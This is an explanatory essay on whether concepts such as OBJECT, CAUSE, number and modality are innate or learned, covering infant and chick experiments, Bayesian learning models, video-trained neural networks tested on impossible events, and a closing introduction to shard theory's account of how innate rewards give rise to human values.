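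Carey does not infer that a concept is innate just because it goes beyond perception. The concept SEVEN goes beyond perception, and she thinks children learn it. She also does not think that the parts of an adult's definition must be innate. A chemist may define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but no baby starts with the concept ATOMIC NUMBER. She thinks people can learn new primitive concepts by a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, but this requires external symbols, such as number words or mathematical notation, which young babies don't have. Babies can learn by association that a patch which vanishes at one edge of a larger patch tends to reappear at the other, but this is a generalisation about patches, and Carey knows of no process that would turn it into one about objects. She concludes that if babies who cannot talk already represent objects, agents, number and causes,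 these representations are probably innate.

### Carey's marks of core cognition

Carey uses "core cognition" for three systems that work in infancy. One represents middle-sized objects and the causal and spatial relations between them, another represents agents and their goals, and the third represents number. She counts their output as conceptual partly because infants reason with it. In one task, infants who have seen crackers go into two buckets crawl to the bucket that holds more cracker. To do this, they must remember the crackers once they are out of sight and compare the two amounts.

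In other ways the systems resemble perception. Carey lists four similarities, the most important being that they have innate input analysers. A dedicated input analyser detects only one kind of thing. For example, the mechanism that works out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images does not work out colour. Innate analysers may solve the problem behind the perceptual test. Agents have no common look, but an analyser might respond to a few cues that often go with agency and produce a representation of an agent, so the baby would not have to discover the connection. It is still unclear which cues come first. Carey suggests that babies might recognise agents by how they move and interact, and then learn what they look like, or might start from faces and learn how things with faces behave. A third possibility is that evolution provided both analysers, as it seems to have done for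 chicks, which need to recognise their mother.

The systems also keep working throughout life. Adults who track several moving objects at once rely mainly on where the objects are and how they move, as infants do. This helps to show that experimenters are studying the same system at both ages, not an early guess that children later replace. Lasting for life is weak evidence that a system is innate, since people also keep their first language for life, and that is learned.

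The long evolutionary history of these systems is better evidence. Newborn goats perceive depth and newly hatched chicks represent objects, though they have had almost no opportunity to learn. Carey calls this indirect evidence about humans, because it shows only that evolution can build an analyser with this kind of output.

The fourth similarity is iconic format, in which parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing, as in a picture. Number is the clearest example. The representation of 2 seems to be contained in the representation of 3, as a shorter length is contained in a longer one. As with lengths, how easily someone can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio, which is called Weber's law. Of the four similarities, this one is the weakest evidence that anything is innate, but it indicates what infants cannot think. Such a system could tell 10 from 20 without having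 a symbol for exactly seven. The philosopher Gauker objects that a picture-like symbol cannot be a concept, because having the concept OBJECT requires being able to think "that is an object". Carey replies that by "conceptual" she does not mean "language-like".

One of Carey's direct arguments for innateness is based on timing. At about two months, infants begin to show that they represent the hidden parts of objects, treat an object that seems to jump from place to place as two objects, and expect solid things not to pass through each other. By then they have seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times, but they have probably never seen a rod go into a cylinder. Carey argues that if infants were learning each regularity from statistics, they should learn the ones they have seen most often first. This is a good argument against learning one regularity at a time, but it is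 weaker against a learner that can form general hypotheses early, since one such hypothesis might cover all three cases.

Carey also holds that failure on a task is weaker evidence than success. Babies between 7 and 12 months old often keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. She attributes this partly to poor control over their actions, so it need not mean that they have lost track of the toy. That is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if successes count for it and failures are discounted, and the psychologist Poulin-Dubois has questioned whether anything could falsify Carey's view. Carey replies that a critic would have to both undermine the evidence that young infants have these representations and describe how infants could learn them from simpler ones.

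### Spelke's six systems

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Elizabeth Spelke (2024) argues for six systems of core knowledge, each with its own subject and limits.

| System | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that hold together and move along continuous paths | What kind of thing each object is |
| Places | Distances and directions in the surrounding layout | Landmarks, such as one coloured wall |
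| Number | Roughly how many things there are | Exact large numbers |
| Forms | The shapes and uses of things such as plants | Unclear, since few people have studied it |
| Agents | Beings that cause changes and act efficiently to reach goals | Cooperation and shared attention |
| Social beings | Individuals who share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds | What people do with objects |

She places these systems between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched.

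The systems do not combine freely in young infants. Nine-month-olds smile at people who copy their otherwise pointless gestures, but not at people who copy what they do with objects. Ten-month-olds who have watched two people talking expect them to turn and face each other again after the two swap places, but younger infants don't. Spelke explains this by proposing that young infants see a movement either as an action on an object or as a social gesture, never as both. Cain adds that Spelke gives language a large role in combining the systems later.

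CAUSE does fairly well on this list. In one experiment, three-month-olds repeatedly watched a video of a hand reaching over a barrier to an object that lit up when touched. When the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout path, as if they expected it to go straight to the object. The effect disappeared when the object lit up without being touched. It is hard to see why such a small visual difference would change what infants expect of the hand unless they treat the hand as the cause of the light only when it touches the object. But infants can see contact, so a sceptic could say that they respond to touching rather than to causing.

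BELIEF fails both tests, but Spelke lists new concepts of mental states among the things that children learn in their first six years. A nativist can therefore allow that people learn some concepts that fail both, if they start with the right systems. None of the six systems includes GOOD either, and Spelke says in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) that moral evaluation probably develops through learning.

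### Hidden rods, syllables and animals raised in the dark

Most experiments on infants' knowledge measure how long infants look at events. Infants tend to look longer at a change than at a repetition, so an experimenter can show them one event until they lose interest and then see which new event regains their attention.

In the experiments with rods, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked equally at both, so they seem to have had no expectation about what was behind the block. Infants who had seen the two visible ends move back and forth together looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently taken the ends to be parts of one object.

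Spelke and her colleagues also tested whether the infants were responding to the rod's movement or only to the movement of its image in their eyes. They put the infants in a moving chair. In one condition the rod moved with the chair, so its image stayed in the same place, and in another the rod stood still while its image shifted. The infants perceived a connected rod only when the rod itself moved. This is good evidence that they were tracking a body in space rather than a pattern in their field of view.

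Newborns usually fail this task, but they succeed when the rod moves in rapid jumps. That kind of motion suits an older part of the visual system, below the cortex. Newly hatched chicks can also perceive partly hidden objects. Both results fit Carey's suggestion that younger babies fail partly because they don't notice the rod's two ends moving together.

Cain describes a different experiment, which tested whether infants expect hidden objects to stay solid. Four-month-olds watched a screen swing up from a table and over through 180 degrees until they were bored. The experimenters then put a block in its path. In one event, the rising screen hid the block and stopped when it reached it. In the other, an experimenter secretly removed the block, and the screen swung all the way over. The infants looked longer at the full swing. Since they had already grown bored with that movement, novelty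 can't easily explain the result.

Infants' knowledge of objects is also surprisingly poor. Fei Xu and Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a shoe that did the same on the other side. When the screen came down to reveal only one object, the infants were not surprised, although other measures showed that they had noticed the difference between a duck and a shoe. When there were two screens with a gap between them, infants did look longer at a single object, because nothing could have crossed the gap unseen. So the infants count objects by their paths through space and ignore differences that adults would use. A learner who had acquired the concept of an object from appearances would presumably make the opposite mistake, counting objects by how they look and ignoring their paths.

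Experiments on number test abstraction more directly, because they can combine two senses. Newborns heard strings of syllables while looking at arrays of objects, and they looked longer at arrays that roughly matched the syllables in number. They did this when the numbers were 4 and 12, a ratio of 3 to 1, but not when they were 4 and 8. By six months, infants can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 2 to 1. Infants can also do rough arithmetic. When ten objects disappear behind a screen and five come out, they look longer if the screen lifts to reveal ten than if it reveals five. Spelke admits that it is hard to determine whether the number system is innate, because it applies to such varied things.

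Researchers cannot deprive human babies of experience to rule out learning, but they can do this with animals. Eleanor Gibson built a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other, both covered by glass that the animal couldn't see. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first. As their sight improved over a few days, they began to avoid the deep side, even though their experience on the cliff had given them evidence that it was safe.

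These results concern depth perception, but Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues have applied the same method to objects. They studied chicks that had just hatched or whose surroundings they had controlled from the start. Spelke reports that the chicks represented objects as solid, as moving continuously and as still existing when out of sight. This is probably the strongest evidence that an animal can have something like the concept OBJECT without learning it. It is weaker evidence about people, who might come to represent objects this way through a different process.

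Animals also represent things they cannot perceive when they navigate. Carruthers describes the Saharan desert ant, which wanders from its nest across featureless sand until it finds food, then heads straight home by keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres from its nest, and its direct route home runs in a direction it has never walked. Toddlers have a comparable ability, with an odd limitation. Spelke and Linda Hermer turned 18-month-olds around in a rectangular room until they were disoriented, then let them look for a hidden toy. The toddlers used the shape of the room and ignored a brightly coloured wall, as rats do.

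Critics such as Adolph and Schmuckler object that researchers infer too much from how long babies look at things, making "rich interpretations based on lean 'looking-time' behaviors." Spelke replies that infants look to explore, that studies of reaching support the findings about objects, and that newborn animals that can already walk give similar results. She also denies that the interpretations are rich, since by her account the babies can't tell that a duck has turned into a shoe.

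### The argument from initial representational access

Laurence and Margolis (2024) think that the innate starting point is much larger than six systems. In *The building blocks of thought*, they give seven arguments for concept nativism: from early development, animals, universality, initial representational access, neural wiring, prepared learning, and cognitive and behavioural quirks. They present these arguments as a single inference to the best explanation, so none has to prove the case alone.

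Laurence and Margolis complain in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (2015) that some empiricists treat their own view as the default and demand proof from everyone else. The usual reason is that one way of acquiring concepts is simpler than two. But Cain points out that the rest of the body consists of specialised organs, and that spiders don't learn to spin webs, so a mind with no specialised parts would be an exception in nature. Laurence and Margolis suggest that people probably have innate concepts or specialised learning systems for many subjects, including food, danger, kinship, dominance, norms, morality and logic.

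The argument from initial representational access is the closest to the two tests. According to this argument, a learner must be able to represent a subject before she can learn anything about it. Margolis and Laurence use the example of possibility and necessity, which philosophers call modality.

Everything that a child sees or touches is actual. She can see that a cup is near the edge of the table and stays there, but she can't see that it might have fallen. Noticing that some things never happen does not help much. Suppose one ball would fit under the sofa but has never rolled there, and another has never been there because it is too big. If the child can represent only what does and doesn't happen, she has the same record for both balls and cannot state that only one of them could go there. She would also have no reason to look for this difference. Margolis and Laurence say that such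 a learner would need "some initial glimmer" of how things could be otherwise.

Definitions do not solve the problem. Logicians can define possibility in terms of necessity:

possibly p = not necessarily not p

They can also define necessity in terms of possibility. A child who had NECESSARY and NOT could build POSSIBLE, so POSSIBLE would pass the definability test for her. A child who had neither modal concept could not use either definition. The same might be true of GOOD, BAD and OUGHT, if people can define them only in terms of one another.

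This looks like Fodor's argument, but it applies to fewer concepts. Fodor's covered every concept without a definition, including DOG. A child without DOG can still represent animals, shapes and kinds, and can use those to learn about dogs, but a child without any modal concepts seems to have nothing similar to work with. It is hard to decide how much a learner needs to start with, though. The argument relies on nobody being able to see how a learner could get from the actual to the possible, and someone may yet find a way.

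Spelke thinks that representations of possibility build on the brain's system for representing places. The brains of rats and people contain place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier on a familiar route, it pauses, and its place cells fire in sequences that match the different ways round. A regular rhythm accompanies the firing when the rat is travelling, but short bursts accompany it when the rat is rehearsing routes. The bursts may help the rat to compare routes without later remembering journeys it never made. Researchers have found the sequences even in animals that have never taken any action, so Spelke agrees that representations of possibility may be innate.

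Her proposal gives Margolis and Laurence much of what they wanted, since planning involves representing something that isn't actual. But similar bursts also occur when people remember past events, so the brain must have some other way of separating what could happen from what did happen. Representing a few possible routes also falls far short of having the concept NECESSARY, since a rat can choose the shorter route without thinking about what must be so.

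### Whether more innate content makes learning harder

Margolis and Laurence report that Spelke has two reasons for not adding many more innate concepts to her list. Newborns show no sign of having them, and she thinks they would make learning harder, because a learner who can combine more concepts has more hypotheses to consider. She calls this problem "the curse of a compositional mind".

Suppose a learner makes each hypothesis by filling three slots with any of her concepts. With 10 concepts she can make 10³ = 1,000 hypotheses, and with 100 she can make 100³ = 1,000,000, most of which will be useless.

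Margolis and Laurence reply that starting with few concepts doesn't remove the problem. A learner with only sensory concepts may combine them forever and never reach the right hypothesis, because she can't state it. They add that adults have many more abstract concepts than infants, yet still learn. This second point is less convincing, because adults acquired most of their concepts one at a time, along with experience of when each is useful. A newborn who had them all at once would lack that experience.

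Bayes' rule supports Margolis and Laurence up to a point. If all the hypotheses start out equally probable, picking out one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and picking out one of 1,000,000 takes about 20. So this thousandfold increase in hypotheses only doubles the evidence needed, whereas no amount of evidence can lead a learner to a hypothesis she cannot form. Spelke's worry is more serious if it is about search, because a child can't check a million hypotheses against everything she sees, and she may never think of the right one.

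Margolis and Laurence's solution is to posit innate constraints as well as innate concepts. If the learner with 100 concepts tries only the 10 that concern animals when she is looking at an animal, she again has 1,000 hypotheses to consider. Spelke's separate systems already narrow the search in this way, and Margolis and Laurence think many other constraints do too, including biases of attention and rules of thumb for particular subjects. Learning therefore depends on which concepts the learner applies to which problems, not only on how many innate concepts she has.

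### The developmental objection

Carey's evidence about objects comes mostly from infants who are at least two months old, and her evidence about agents from infants of at least five months. Carey says this is a lot of time for learning. Some developmental psychologists go further and reject the division between innate and learned abilities. Moore and Lewkowicz (not the Moore who wrote *Principia Ethica*) define learning as "functional changes that result from experiences". By this definition, much learning happens before birth, so a newborn's abilities could all depend on it. They also hold that researchers should treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. For example, raising a chick in the dark rules out only light, so warmth, sound or activity in the chick's own brain could still be crucial.

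Spelke replies that this definition of learning is too broad, since it would count a concussion from a fall as learning if it changed how someone thinks. She also says the standard of proof is impossible to meet, because no experiment can remove every source of stimulation from a living animal, including its own heartbeat. If researchers had to assume that experience was responsible until they had ruled all of it out, experiments on infants' learning would be unnecessary too, because the conclusion would be settled in advance.

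Spelke's definition is slightly narrower than Carey's "not learned". For Spelke, a system is innate if it is "present and functional" when an infant first gets information from encounters with the things it applies to. An ability that matured without learning at age ten, after years of such encounters, would be innate for Carey but not for Spelke. By either definition, a chick's representation of objects can be innate even if it needs warmth to develop, as long as the chick did not get it from information about objects.

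Part of the dispute is about which question to ask. Moore and Lewkowicz want to know everything that goes into building an ability, and calling an ability "innate" does not explain that. Spelke wants to know whether infants get their knowledge of objects from encounters with objects. Controlled rearing can answer that for chicks, but the answer for human infants is less direct. Reid, another critic, suggests fetuses may learn something from light that reaches the womb. Spelke thinks this can explain only a little, because the rats and chicks in most of these studies were in darkness before and after birth or hatching, yet they see at least as well as newborn babies.

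Spelke does think that experience of a sort shapes the brain before birth, but she thinks the brain itself generates the most important part of that experience. In fetal mice, spontaneous activity in the retina resembles what a mouse sees as it runs forward. Spelke guesses that other activity before birth might simulate solid bodies moving and colliding, and so prepare the infant for its first encounter with objects.

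## The empiricist view: general learning can build abstract concepts

Empiricists think that people can learn even concepts like CAUSE and BELIEF, which fail both the definability test and the perceptual test. A learner's evidence for such a concept would be how well it explains many different observations at once. For example, a baby might learn that events have causes from thousands of pushes and splashes together, even though no single one shows it. If this is right, babies could have abstract ideas at an early age even if those ideas aren't innate.

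### What a few bags of marbles reveal about the next one

The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest of that bag is black too. One marble would normally be weak evidence, but she has come to believe that each bag in this stack holds marbles of one colour. Goodman called such a belief an overhypothesis, because it determines which hypotheses about the next bag are worth considering.

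Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could get an overhypothesis from data. Their learner works at two levels at once. At the lower level, it estimates the mix of colours in each bag. At the upper level, it estimates two numbers that describe the whole stack. One is β, the share of black marbles overall. The other is α, which is small if each bag tends to hold one colour and large if each bag has much the same mix as the stack. Once the learner has drawn one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is black is

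(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that half the marbles in the stack are black and that the learner considers only three values of α, which it initially treats as equally likely. It draws four marbles from each of three bags, and the four from each bag match.

| α | What the bags are like | Probability at the start | Probability after three bags | Chance that a new bag's second marble matches its first |
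|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Nearly always one colour | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Often mostly one colour | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Usually well mixed | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

If α is 1, four marbles from one bag all match with probability 0.75 × 0.833 × 0.875 = 0.547, so the probability of three such bags is about 0.16. If α is 0.02, the probability is about 0.95, so the evidence strongly favours that value. Before seeing any bags, the learner would have assigned a 76% chance that a new bag's second marble matches its first. After three bags, it assigns 95%.

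Kemp and colleagues' full model considers every value of α and β. Given 20 marbles from each of 20 single-colour bags and one black marble from a new bag, it estimates that about 99% of the new bag is black. A model that cannot learn at the upper level estimates 75%, however many bags it is given. The overhypothesis also applies to colours the learner has never seen. If the new bag yields a green marble, a learner who believes that each bag has one colour will expect more green ones.

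Something similar may explain why children extend new nouns by shape, a habit that Laurence and Margolis use to explain how a child learns DOG. Linda Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds four made-up nouns. Each noun named two objects of the same shape but different size, texture and colour. Afterwards, the toddlers saw a new object with a new name and had to choose another of the same kind from three options. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a replication, although 19-month-olds do not normally favour shape in this task. The toddlers also learned more nouns outside the laboratory. Kemp and colleagues' model, given the same eight training objects, also generalises by shape. But the model implies that toddlers who saw the objects without hearing names should have extended the habit to new objects too, and they did not. They may not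 have realised that the objects in each pair belonged together.

General knowledge can come before particular knowledge. Suppose the learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs are mixed. It will know little about any one bag, but it will be fairly sure that bags in this stack are mixed. This weakens Carey's argument from timing. Kemp and colleagues suggest that a child could learn that objects in general are rigid and hold together before knowing much about how any particular object looks or moves. But their model starts with marbles already sorted into bags, and a baby would have to find the objects first.

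Kemp and colleagues accept that their learner needs a starting point. The modeller has to specify that colour is worth recording and roughly what values of α to expect. They hope that adding more and more general levels would end in an assumption simple enough to be called innate without controversy. The learner is also limited to the set of hypotheses it started with, so Fodor's argument still applies to it. But it does acquire an inductive bias, and nativists have often said that such biases must be innate.

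### Learning what causes are

A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. On one influential account, a cause differs from a mere correlate in that intervening on the cause changes its effect. An intervention, such as pushing the needle, is not caused by anything else in the system and acts directly on only one thing.

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, asked whether a learner could work this out from data. (This Goodman is not the philosopher of the marbles.) Their simulated learner observes 50 small systems, each with four variables, and gets a record of each variable's value on each trial. It has a stock of eleven possible laws in a logical language. The language includes a relation R(x, y), meaning that x affects y, and a symbol A that means nothing at first. Two of the laws are:

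- For all x and y, if x is an A, then y does not affect x.
- For all x, if x is an A, then x affects at most one thing.

Together these laws make A mean INTERVENTION. The stock also includes laws that are wrong for causes, such as the law that nothing affects anything. The learner can form 691 consistent theories by combining up to five laws, and it starts by treating them all as equally probable. It tries to find the right theory while working out which of 543 possible patterns of influence each system has.

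In most runs, the learner found the right theory with fewer than 30 observations per system. By about 60, it worked out the individual systems as well as a learner that had the theory from the start. It usually found the theory before it understood most of the systems, an effect that Goodman and colleagues call the "blessing of abstraction". The learner gets evidence about the theory from every system, but evidence about a system's wiring only from that system. For the same reason, it learned more from a few observations of many systems than from many observations of a few.

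The symbol A starts with no meaning and gets one from its place in a set of laws, like the physics terms in Ned Block's example. Fodor could reply that the learner was able to state all those laws before it saw any data.

The learner also needed help noticing interventions. In the first simulations, each variable came with a feature that marked every intervention. When Goodman and colleagues removed all such features, learning became extremely slow. But a feature that marked only half of the interventions worked almost as well as a perfect one, even alongside a useless feature. They suggest that babies may have several rough detectors like this, such as a feeling of their own effort when they shake a rattle, a detector for agents and the perception of one object launching another. Goodman and colleagues call their position "minimal nativism", the view that people start with a rich general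 language of thought, powerful ways of drawing inferences and a few weak detectors, but no theory of causes. If this also works for values, an innate signal that picks out only some bad acts might be enough to start a child learning the concept BAD.

The simulation is limited evidence that CAUSE can be learned, because the relation R was in the learner's language from the start, along with the assumption that influence runs in one direction and changes probabilities. If CAUSE is just the idea that one thing affects another, the learner never had to acquire it. It did learn how interventions reveal causes, which is a large part of what adults know about causation. The learner also compared all 691 theories with all the data, which no child could do, though Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum later showed that a random search can find abstract theories with less computation. Two-year-olds do seem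 to rely on cues like the ones in the simulation. They make better use of an intervention in an unfamiliar system if a person performs it, if the objects touch or if an adult describes it in causal language.

### Concepts from perception and concepts from other people

Jean Mandler proposes that babies form their first concepts from spatial summaries such as "starts moving by itself". If so, those concepts should be general, since the same summary applies to a spider and a horse. Mandler and Laraine McDonough tested this by giving babies of 9 and 11 months a series of toys to handle. The babies distinguished animals from vehicles, even toy birds from toy planes with outstretched wings, but they did not distinguish dogs from rabbits or fish.

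The birds and planes looked alike, so the babies were not just responding to overall appearance, but they may still have been using some visible detail. David Rakison and George Butterworth found that toddlers often sorted such toys by whether they had legs or wheels. Mandler's account also works better for ANIMAL than for BELIEF, since it is hard to see how a summary of paths and contacts could represent what someone thinks.

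In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn about mental states from other people, much as they learn to read. Nobody has genes for reading, but years of teaching turn general abilities to see, remember and associate into a fast, specialised skill. On Heyes's view, the boy who watches his father search an empty coat pocket learns the concept BELIEF because adults keep saying things like "Daddy thinks his keys are in there".

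The usual test of the concept of false belief is to ask where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. The first deaf people to use Nicaraguan Sign Language had few signs for mental states, and as adults they did worse on such tests than younger signers. They improved after learning more of these signs. In Samoa, where adults tend to avoid speculating about what others think, many children pass the test years later than children in Europe and North America.

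These findings show that language matters a great deal to how people reason about beliefs, but they don't settle where the concept comes from. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in its real location despite having reason to think it was elsewhere. Later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results, and Heyes thinks simpler processes can explain them. Her account also leaves open how the child connects the word "thinks" with something nobody can see, and how anyone got the concept before there were adults to teach it.

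### Video models and impossible events

Researchers can use computer models to test what a general learner gets from experience alone. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a neural network that learns from ordinary videos. During training, the researchers hide parts of each video and the network predicts the summary it would produce if it saw them, rather than their individual pixels. This lets it ignore details such as the flicker of leaves.

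The researchers then adapted the method that psychologists use with infants. They showed the network pairs of videos that differed in one respect, which made one of them physically impossible. In the impossible video, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. The network predicted its summary of the coming frames, and the researchers measured how far this prediction was from its summary of the actual frames. They called the difference "surprise" and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video produced more of it, so guessing would get 50%.

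V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third, while untrained copies scored close to chance. On the first set, V-JEPA did at least as well as human volunteers. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but no better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without innate core knowledge.

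The models did much worse on a harder test, IntPhys 2, which has moving cameras and more natural scenes. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. It scored 50%. A version trained on over 1.7 million hours scored 52%, and people score about 96%.

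A model's total surprise score can also be right even when the model shows no extra surprise at the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured surprise only there. For an early version of a model they trained on children's head-camera video, this changed the result on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the total score was right but there was no extra surprise at the impossible event itself. After full training, the model still scored near 50% on one test and in the mid-50s on another. Larger models trained on internet video did better, and their scores on some kinds of event stayed fairly high when Xu and Cai measured surprise only at the marked places and times.

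Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got far better results from children's video with a different design. Their network sees one frame and a tenth of another, taken less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. This encourages it to learn how things look from the first frame and how they move from the second. To find an object in a picture, the researchers pretend that one small patch has moved and have the network predict what else would move. They count whatever would move with the patch as part of the same object. Infants seemed to follow a similar rule when they watched Spelke's half-hidden rod.

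The researchers trained this network on 868 hours of video from 34 children. It found objects nearly as well as systems trained on human labels, and it scored close to 100% on most parts of a physics test in which a hand pushes, lifts or supports things. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings just once, in chronological order. A V-JEPA model trained on the same children's video did worse on the physics test. But the test is fairly lenient, because the network is given the hand's final position and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The test also leaves out hidden objects, because the network has no memory beyond two frames.

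Researchers have given similar tests to multimodal models, which handle text as well as images or video. Garrido and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL pairs of videos and asked which video in each pair was impossible. Both models scored close to chance, but they date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from these results. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces a newer test, IntPhys-X, in which a model needs both sight and sound to tell which event is impossible. Even a perfect score from a multimodal model would be weak evidence about infants, because these models learn from text written by people who already have the concepts. They are more like the child in Heyes's account, who learns from what adults say.

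### Chicks and networks in the same room

Comparing a network with a child is hard because nobody knows exactly what the child has seen, but researchers can control what a chick sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses results from 35 chicks that hatched in the dark and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks later recognised the object from eleven new angles. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded 10,000 images from a simulated animal's point of view and trained networks on them.

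The trained networks distinguished the chicks' object from an unfamiliar one 68.5% to 82.6% of the time, depending on the learning method. So one object in a bare room provides enough information to learn a lot about how objects look from other angles. The networks had some extra help, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images to read out the answers. But the networks still beat chance when the labelled images covered only one range of angles.

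Machines had a harder time learning to act on what they saw. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, a 2023 study, reports on artificial agents raised in copies of the chicks' chambers. Only some of the agents imprinted on their object as chicks do, and their visual learning fell far short of the chicks'.

### What the designers supplied

Nativists can accept these results and ask how much of the success comes from the networks' design. Untrained networks in the chick study already scored between 60.1% and 76.1%, and those with more layers scored higher. These were convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions about space, such as that nearby pixels belong together. Training raised the best small network from 60.1% to 88.9%, but the largest gained only about 4 points from the same method. Built-in structure could replace much of the learning in these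 networks.

The training objective is unlearned too. Researchers chose to train V-JEPA to predict summaries rather than pixels, and networks that predict pixels did much worse on Garrido and colleagues' tests. Aw and colleagues accept this point and call their view "architectural nativism". They think evolution may have supplied the network's general structure, its way of learning and the procedures for getting answers out of it, while experience supplies the content. They present this as a challenge to nativists who posit many innate concepts. But one of their procedures treats things that move together as one object, which is close to what Spelke says infants know about objects. Margolis and Laurence would also count an unlearned procedure for finding objects as a specialised mechanism, and so as support for nativism.

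Another reply is that the networks need far more data than infants get. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA beat chance with only 128 hours of different video, but it saw that video about 2,000 times, which amounts to 30 years of viewing. Aw and colleagues' results have weakened this reply, since their 868 hours of recordings equal only about three months of a baby's waking life. However, the recordings come from children aged about five months and older, who can hold things up and turn to look at them. Infants show some knowledge of objects at two months, after perhaps 600 waking hours of much blurrier vision.

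Chicks also don't seem to learn about hidden objects by tracking whatever regularities they see. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times. When the object later hid and stayed hidden, all four spent more time by the screen it had gone behind, as did four chicks raised in a normal virtual world. A learner that only tracked regularities should have gone to the other screen. The groups were small, but every chick showed the effect over many trials. Experience still matters in other ways. Chicks that see objects jump about in plain view are later worse at finding hidden ones.

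Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation may form before hatching, when waves of activity sweep across the retina. Like objects, these waves hold together and move along continuous paths. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested part of this idea by training transformers on simulated retinal waves. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about space than convolutional networks do. With training, they became sensitive to edges in their early layers and shapes in their later ones, as newborn visual systems are. They also switched from grouping unfamiliar objects by colour to grouping them by shape.

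The researchers present this as support for empiricism, because a general learner produced the structure from its input. But a visual system that formed this way would be innate by Ritchie's conditions, because the waves do not come from the environment. Spelke also gives such activity a role, so the two sides could agree on how the visual system develops but disagree on whether to call it innate.

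### What a successful model proves

If a machine learns something from one kind of experience, it disproves the claim that no learner could. A network that starts without any representation of objects and has one after watching video shows that video contains enough information for some learner to acquire it. For this argument to work, researchers must check what the network started with and whether it has learned the concept or just a useful correlation. The chick study made the first check by testing untrained copies. A high surprise score shows that a network predicts some events better than others, but Carey also requires a concept to play a part in central reasoning, which none of the surprise tests measures.

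A model's failure to learn a concept is weaker evidence for nativism than a model's success is against it, because a better model might succeed. For example, V-JEPA learned little physics from children's video, but a network with a different design learned much more from similar recordings.

A network's success also doesn't show that children learn the same way, because evolution may have given babies something that the network has to learn. The evidence would be better if the network's course of learning matched children's too. Aw and colleagues' network reached most of its final ability to judge depth after about 5% of its training and to predict simple physical events after 9%, but took 70% to get as far with picking out objects. They say that nobody yet has matching tests for children, and that the order may partly reflect how hard each test was. It would be much stronger evidence that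 babies learn about objects in a similar way if a network trained on a baby's experience made the same mistake about the duck and the shoe as Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds, at the same stage, and later stopped making it.

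## Two accounts of how innate rewards give rise to human values

Someone can know what hurts people and still not mind hurting them. Two accounts from alignment research address why most people do mind. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, caring about others develops from a few simple innate rewards, such as those a baby gets from a sweet taste or a smiling face. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people also need innate rewards that depend on how others seem to feel.

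Neither account puts GOOD or HARM in the acquisition base. Pope, Turner and Byrnes all hold that the cortex starts out mostly unstructured, that people learn their concepts within their lifetimes, and that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts came just before it. They also agree that genes can't simply attach a reward to a learned concept, because genes can't specify where in the brain the concept will form. They disagree about how much the genes build into the rewards.

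### How a child comes to value a friend

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. A shard is a learned influence that affects decisions in particular contexts. On this view, a person's values are a collection of shards rather than a single ranking of all possible outcomes.

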